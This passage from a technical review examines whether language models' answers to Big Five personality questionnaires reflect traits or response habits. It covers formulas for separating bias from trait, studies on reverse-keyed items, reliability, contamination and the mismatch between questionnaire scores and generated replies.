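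Chat training also teaches a model to recognize a questionnaire, so even a clear result would not separate that skill from the other effects of chat training. A further comparison could isolate the skill by training only one of two copies of a base model on multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues show that such training is practical, but they gave it to all their models, so they have no comparison group.

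No published study seems to have tested base models and their chat versions with every combination of instructions, stems and examples. The closest may be *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, which gave the same test, TRAIT, to four base models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo) and their chat versions. The paper also found that answers to TRAIT changed less across three prompts than answers to the BFI and IPIP-NEO did, so TRAIT would be a useful addition to a study of the full set of combinations.

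## Whether consistent answers show a trait or a response habit

A model that answers 4 to every item on two separate runs is consistent, but its answers reveal nothing about its personality. Psychologists call the habit of favouring one end of the scale, or one label, whatever the item says, a response bias. In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported that chat models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

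In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured the response habit in 56 chat models and concluded that it accounts for most of the differences between the models' scores.

### Separating the trait from the habit

Their method starts with a formula for a single rating. On a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3, respondent $i$ gives item $j$ the rating

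$$x_{ij} = 3 + k_j(\theta_i - 3) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level therefore raises ratings on forward-keyed items and lowers them on reverse-keyed items, while a positive bias raises ratings on both.

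The noise mostly cancels in an average over many items. Before any flipping, the mean ratings of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are then

$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b \qquad\qquad \bar{R}_r = 6 - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat{\theta} = 3 + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat{b} = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - 3$$

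So the trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two means, and the bias estimate is half their sum minus the midpoint. A few invented respondents show how this works:

| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable, no habit | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Sociable, rates everything a point too high | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
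| Answers 2 to everything | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Answers 3 to everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

On a balanced scale, the trait estimate equals the ordinary trait score, so the model that always answers 4 looks average, and its habit shows up only in the bias estimate.

The method can't distinguish a model that answers 3 to everything from a moderate person who read each item carefully. A strong response habit can also hide an extreme trait, because ratings can't go below 1 or above 5. A respondent with a bias of 1 can only get a trait estimate between 2 and 4. One who answers 5 to everything has a bias of 2 and can only get a trait estimate of 3, which looks like an average trait level.

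### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to 10 commercial ones, including Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models. Each model answered each item once, in a fresh context, without a persona and at temperature 0. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in habit, both means will rise and fall together. The correlations had opposite signs in the two groups:

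| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

These correlations convert directly into shares of variance. If $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait across respondents and $\sigma_b^2$ that of the bias, the covariance of the two means is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. Leaving noise aside, each mean has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2$. The correlation $\rho$ is the first divided by the second, which gives

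$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

By this formula, response bias made up 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items. Leaving them out lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, but the estimated share of bias was still roughly 78 to 87%.

Misread negations don't explain this pattern well. A model that overlooks the "don't" in "I don't talk a lot" would agree with it for the same reason it agrees with "I am the life of the party", but when the team left out the reverse-keyed items that contain negations, no correlation changed by more than 0.08. A general tendency to agree with users doesn't explain the pattern well either, because some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end.

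Larger open models had only slightly less bias, and the relationship with size wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The commercial models had less bias than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten commercial models.

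The 81 to 90% is a share of the differences between models, not of each model's answers. Suppose chat training gave every model an agreeableness of exactly 4.2. The trait would then have no variance across models, and any remaining differences would come entirely from response habits, even though every model described itself as agreeable. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ranking models than against the claim that they share a profile. Most trait estimates were near the midpoint, which counts somewhat against a shared profile too, but a strong response habit pushes estimates there anyway.

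A tester can also change a profile by choosing different items, because the habit makes the scores from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items differ by twice the bias. Meyer and colleagues found that these differences were larger in the models than in the average human profile, and substantial even in Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

### Why one-sided scales look reliable

Cronbach's alpha rises when the items of a scale vary together, and a response habit can cause this as well as a trait. If $\theta$ is the trait and $b$ is the response bias, then after flipping, a forward-keyed item contributes $\theta + b$ to the score and a reverse-keyed item contributes $\theta - b$, plus noise. The covariance is therefore $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ between two items with the same keying and $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$ between two items with opposite keying. On a scale without reverse-keyed items, bias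 adds to the covariance of every pair.

The table compares two groups of respondents on a ten-item scale. One group differs only in response habit and the other only in the trait. The habit, the trait and the noise in each item are all assumed to have a variance of 1.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha, if only the habit differs | Alpha, if only the trait differs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
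| 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| 5 | −1.11 | 0.91 |

With no reverse-keyed items, alpha can't distinguish the two groups. Two of the ten items on the BFI's openness scale are reverse-keyed, so in this example the scale would look moderately reliable even if no respondent had read the items.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They gave the models the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of attitudes to risk, including questionnaires and choices between gambles. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one gambling task. Across all 29 measures, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. For people, this correlation was −0.41, so reverse-keyed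 items somewhat reduce the consistency of human answers too.

The relationship remained strong whether or not models saw their earlier answers, whether the team used generated answers or token probabilities, and whether the scale ran upward or downward. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't help, because a preference for one label still pushes all the forward-keyed items the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items in a questionnaire, so that the habit and the trait would predict different patterns of answers without any items being rewritten. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

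### Differences within a model and between models

Serapio-García and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models answered the same 300-item inventory very reliably, which looks like a contradiction. Meyer and colleagues list that work among the results that researchers should re-examine for response bias.

For the IPIP-NEO, the re-examination mostly supports Serapio-García and colleagues. Between 40 and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so a response habit would have lowered their alphas. To reach an alpha in the 0.90s for extraversion, a model has to rate sociable statements higher and quiet ones lower when it plays a more sociable character. The argument that consistent answers reflect a response habit is stronger for scales with most items keyed in the same direction.

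Both results can hold because the two teams compared different things. Serapio-García and colleagues compared 1,250 combinations of persona and wording within one model. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models that each answered once as themselves. These invented extraversion figures show how the same model could fit both results:

| Respondent | Trait | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
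| Model A as a quiet gardener | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Model A as an outgoing musician | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Model A without a persona | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Model B without a persona | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

From the gardener to the musician, the mean of the forward-keyed items rises and the mean of the reverse-keyed items falls. Model A's response habit is the same in both cases, so the habit adds nothing to the variance, and alpha will be high. From model A to model B, both means fall by a point, although the two models are equally extraverted.

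High reliability across personas is evidence only that a model plays roles coherently. The comparison across models is a good reason to distrust claims that one chatbot is more extraverted than another, but it isn't evidence about role-playing.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* shows how much alpha can depend on the personas. When chat models answered the BFI with personas, their average alphas were 0.79 to 0.86, similar to those of American college students. When a grid of parameters was varied instead, GPT-4o Mini gave almost the same answers each time, and its alphas were about zero. Despite their good alphas, the persona scores hardly predicted what the models did.

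### Are there five traits?

A questionnaire could be free of response bias and still fail to measure five separate traits. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original items of five Big Five inventories did not suitably describe language models, though versions adapted for language models could. When 244 models answered the best of these inventories, four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. At that level, a model's score on one trait accounts for about 85% of the variation in another.

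In people the five traits are only weakly related. A tendency to describe itself favourably could make them merge in a model's answers, since the model would look open, conscientious, agreeable and calm all at once. A response habit could also contribute if the scales have too few reverse-keyed items to cancel it. Unlike a response habit, favourable self-description depends on what the items say.

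The small differences the team found between models fit well with Meyer and colleagues' results. However, Zierahn and colleagues' 3% is a share of all the variation in scores, while the 81 to 90% is a share of only the variation between models.

When Serapio-García and colleagues told models to show a particular level of one trait, the scores for the other traits mostly stayed fairly steady. In one 62-billion-parameter model, for example, the median openness score remained near 3.00 while the prompts changed each of the other four traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more, but less than when the prompt targeted them directly. These models could distinguish the five traits when the prompt described them, even though chat models don't seem to differ along five dimensions by default.

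*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) suggests that models may differ along dimensions other than the Big Five. Its items describe things that language models do, and the answers formed five stable groups, with names such as "responsiveness", "guardedness" and "verbosity". None matched a Big Five trait. Guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four, which a single habit of agreeing with everything would not easily produce. However, the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios meant to measure the same dimension, with an average correlation of −0.07, so stable answers to one kind of question evidently don't guarantee a stable tendency.

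Whether consistent answers show a trait depends largely on how strictly personality is defined. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, an earlier position paper, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six features of human traits: they are internal, last over time, hold across situations, distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and usefully describe a person. They argue that language models fully meet none of the six. That is a good argument against calling a score a personality in the human sense, but a description of a chatbot's manner could be useful to its users even if that manner lacks some of these features. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues also accept that questionnaires might capture changeable patterns that matter in conversation, provided researchers test this instead of assuming it.

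### Models that recognize the questionnaire

A model might also answer consistently because it knows what the items measure. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the 44-item BFI. The BFI results, averaged over the models, were as follows:

| Task | Average result | For comparison |
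|---|---|---|
| Write out an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number | similarity of 0.36 to the real item | 0.32 for a general definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 34% correct | no clear baseline |
| Name the trait that an item measures | F1 score of 0.96 | 0.20 for guessing |
| Choose the answer that gives a required score | off by 0.37 points | 1.73 for guessing |

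(An F1 score combines how many of a trait's items the model finds with how often its choices are right. A perfect result is 1.)

The paper treats all four as signs of contamination, meaning that the questionnaire was in the models' training data. The third is weak evidence, because anyone who knows the words can tell that "is talkative" concerns extraversion, whether or not they have seen the BFI. Recalling an item from its number is a much better test of memory. On that test, the average model scored little better than a definition of the trait would. GPT-5 was an exception, with a similarity of 0.67 and 84% of the keywords correct.

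The paper also reports how often models refused to reproduce the wording of an item when given its number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.5% of these requests for the BFI and the largest Llama model 97.7%, while GPT-4.1 refused none. The rates don't include refusals to rate an item, so they don't measure how many answers are missing. Refusing also doesn't show ignorance of the questionnaire, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 73% of the missing keywords.

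The fourth task matters most for interpreting scores. GPT-5 and several other models produced the required BFI score almost every time, including on reverse-keyed items. This shows that they can produce a chosen profile on request, but not that they do so when asked only for a rating.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues tested more directly whether recognition affects the answers. They rewrote all 44 BFI items to make the trait less obvious. For instance, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Eight chat models then answered both versions.

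The team measured consistency as the share of variation in a model's ratings that the five trait labels explain. This share averaged 49% for the original items and 24% for the rewritten ones, compared with about 9% for random labels, and it fell in all eight models. Obvious wording therefore seems to explain a good part of the consistency. Some of the drop may instead come from the new items being narrower, since a talkative person may well stop talking when everyone else does. The team didn't give the rewritten items to people, whose answers might also have become less consistent.

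### Questionnaire scores and generated text

Song, Choi and colleagues also compared the questionnaire with the kind of text users see. They used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had filled in a short Big Five questionnaire and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. For example, a reply counts as agreeable if agreeable people tended to rate it as close to their own thinking.

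For each of the eight models, the team calculated the probability of every reply and averaged the logarithms for each trait. They then ranked the five traits from most to least probable and compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaires:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BFI with BFI-10 | 0.77 |
| Replies with BFI | 0.26 |
| Replies with BFI-10 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. The probabilities of replies that people associated with the same trait were no more similar than those of replies grouped at random.

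This test is demanding because the probability of a whole reply depends on its length and phrasing, which can easily mask a weak preference for agreeable content. Correcting for length changed some of the correlations but didn't remove the gap. A ranking of only five traits is also coarse, and the correlations with the BFI ranged from −0.50 in two models to 0.90 in another. The replies were ready-made, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would have written themselves. The replies were at least plausible, since the best of the five typically ranked fourth when the team mixed them with ten replies from the model.

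*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch with tests of sexism, racism and morality. The models' scores didn't match their behaviour in practical tasks and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. These aren't personality tests, but they use the same kind of self-report for the same purpose.

The best evidence that consistent answers show a trait comes from models told what personality to show. Serapio-García and colleagues told four of the more capable models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2-Chat 70B, to show various levels of each trait and had them write social media posts. They collected 56,250 responses per model and rated the match between questionnaire scores and posts as excellent in all four. *LLMs Aren't Human* cites further studies in which prompting a model to show a personality changed its essays, moral choices or risk-taking.

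If an instruction to be outgoing raises a model's extraversion score, its posts will probably sound more outgoing too. Such a match would show that questionnaire scores have some relation to the model's other writing. It can't validate the model's default score, though, because the instruction causes both changes, and a model can follow the same instruction in two tasks without having a stable tendency when there is no instruction.

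How well a prompt's effect on questionnaire answers carries over to other replies also depends on the instruction. Song, Choi and colleagues gave seven models demographic personas, such as an age group or a political orientation. On a questionnaire, the models' values shifted in a similar direction to those of the corresponding groups of Europeans, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction. When values were measured from the probabilities the models assigned to replies, the similarity was −0.03. Serapio-García and colleagues' prompts described the trait itself, whereas a persona such as "80 years old or older" requires the model to infer the associated values. The models apparently do this more readily when answering a questionnaire than when giving advice.

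### Base models and few-shot examples

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chat models. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models and left them to future work, and Han and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions wherever they could. Base models may therefore not have the same habits, or may have them to a different degree.

In a small exception, Song, Choi and colleagues gave the BFI to four base models and their chat versions. They used identical plain prompts with no chat template, and scored the options in both orders. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the five trait labels explained.

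| Pair | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 55% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69% | 32% |
| Average | 38% | 36% |

By this measure, chat training didn't consistently make the answers more coherent, though it did in most other comparisons. The prompt omitted the chat models' template, which may have put them at a disadvantage. If a model gave all 44 items the same rating other than 3, the trait labels would explain only about 4% of the variation after the reverse-scored items were flipped. The base models averaged 38%, so the content of the items must have affected their ratings.

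Consistent answers still don't establish five traits, because a single preference for flattering descriptions would be enough to produce them. A model that rated every flattering statement 5 and every unflattering one 1 would score 100% for consistency, since all its neuroticism items would be 1 and all its other items 5 once the reverse-keyed items are flipped.

Few-shot examples can affect both the trait estimate and the bias estimate. In these invented results, a base model answers the same extraversion scale with three prompts:

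| Prompt | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated examples, mostly rated 4 or 5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Examples that suggest an outgoing person | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

The second prompt makes high numbers more likely for every item. This increases the bias estimate, so a tester with enough reverse-keyed items can detect it. The third prompt changes the forward and reverse means in opposite directions, just as a real difference in extraversion would. The formula attributes the whole change to the trait, although it came from a person the tester invented. Only a comparison across different sets of examples can reveal this error.

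Example ratings in the prompt can also produce high reliability. If a tester gives each simulated respondent a different set of rated items, some sets will suggest outgoing people and others quiet ones. A base model that continues each pattern will answer all the extraversion items to match, so alpha will be high even on a balanced scale, as it can be with personas. Base models were also trained on many of the same web pages as chat models, so they too may recognize a well-known inventory, especially when the prompt includes several of its items already filled in.
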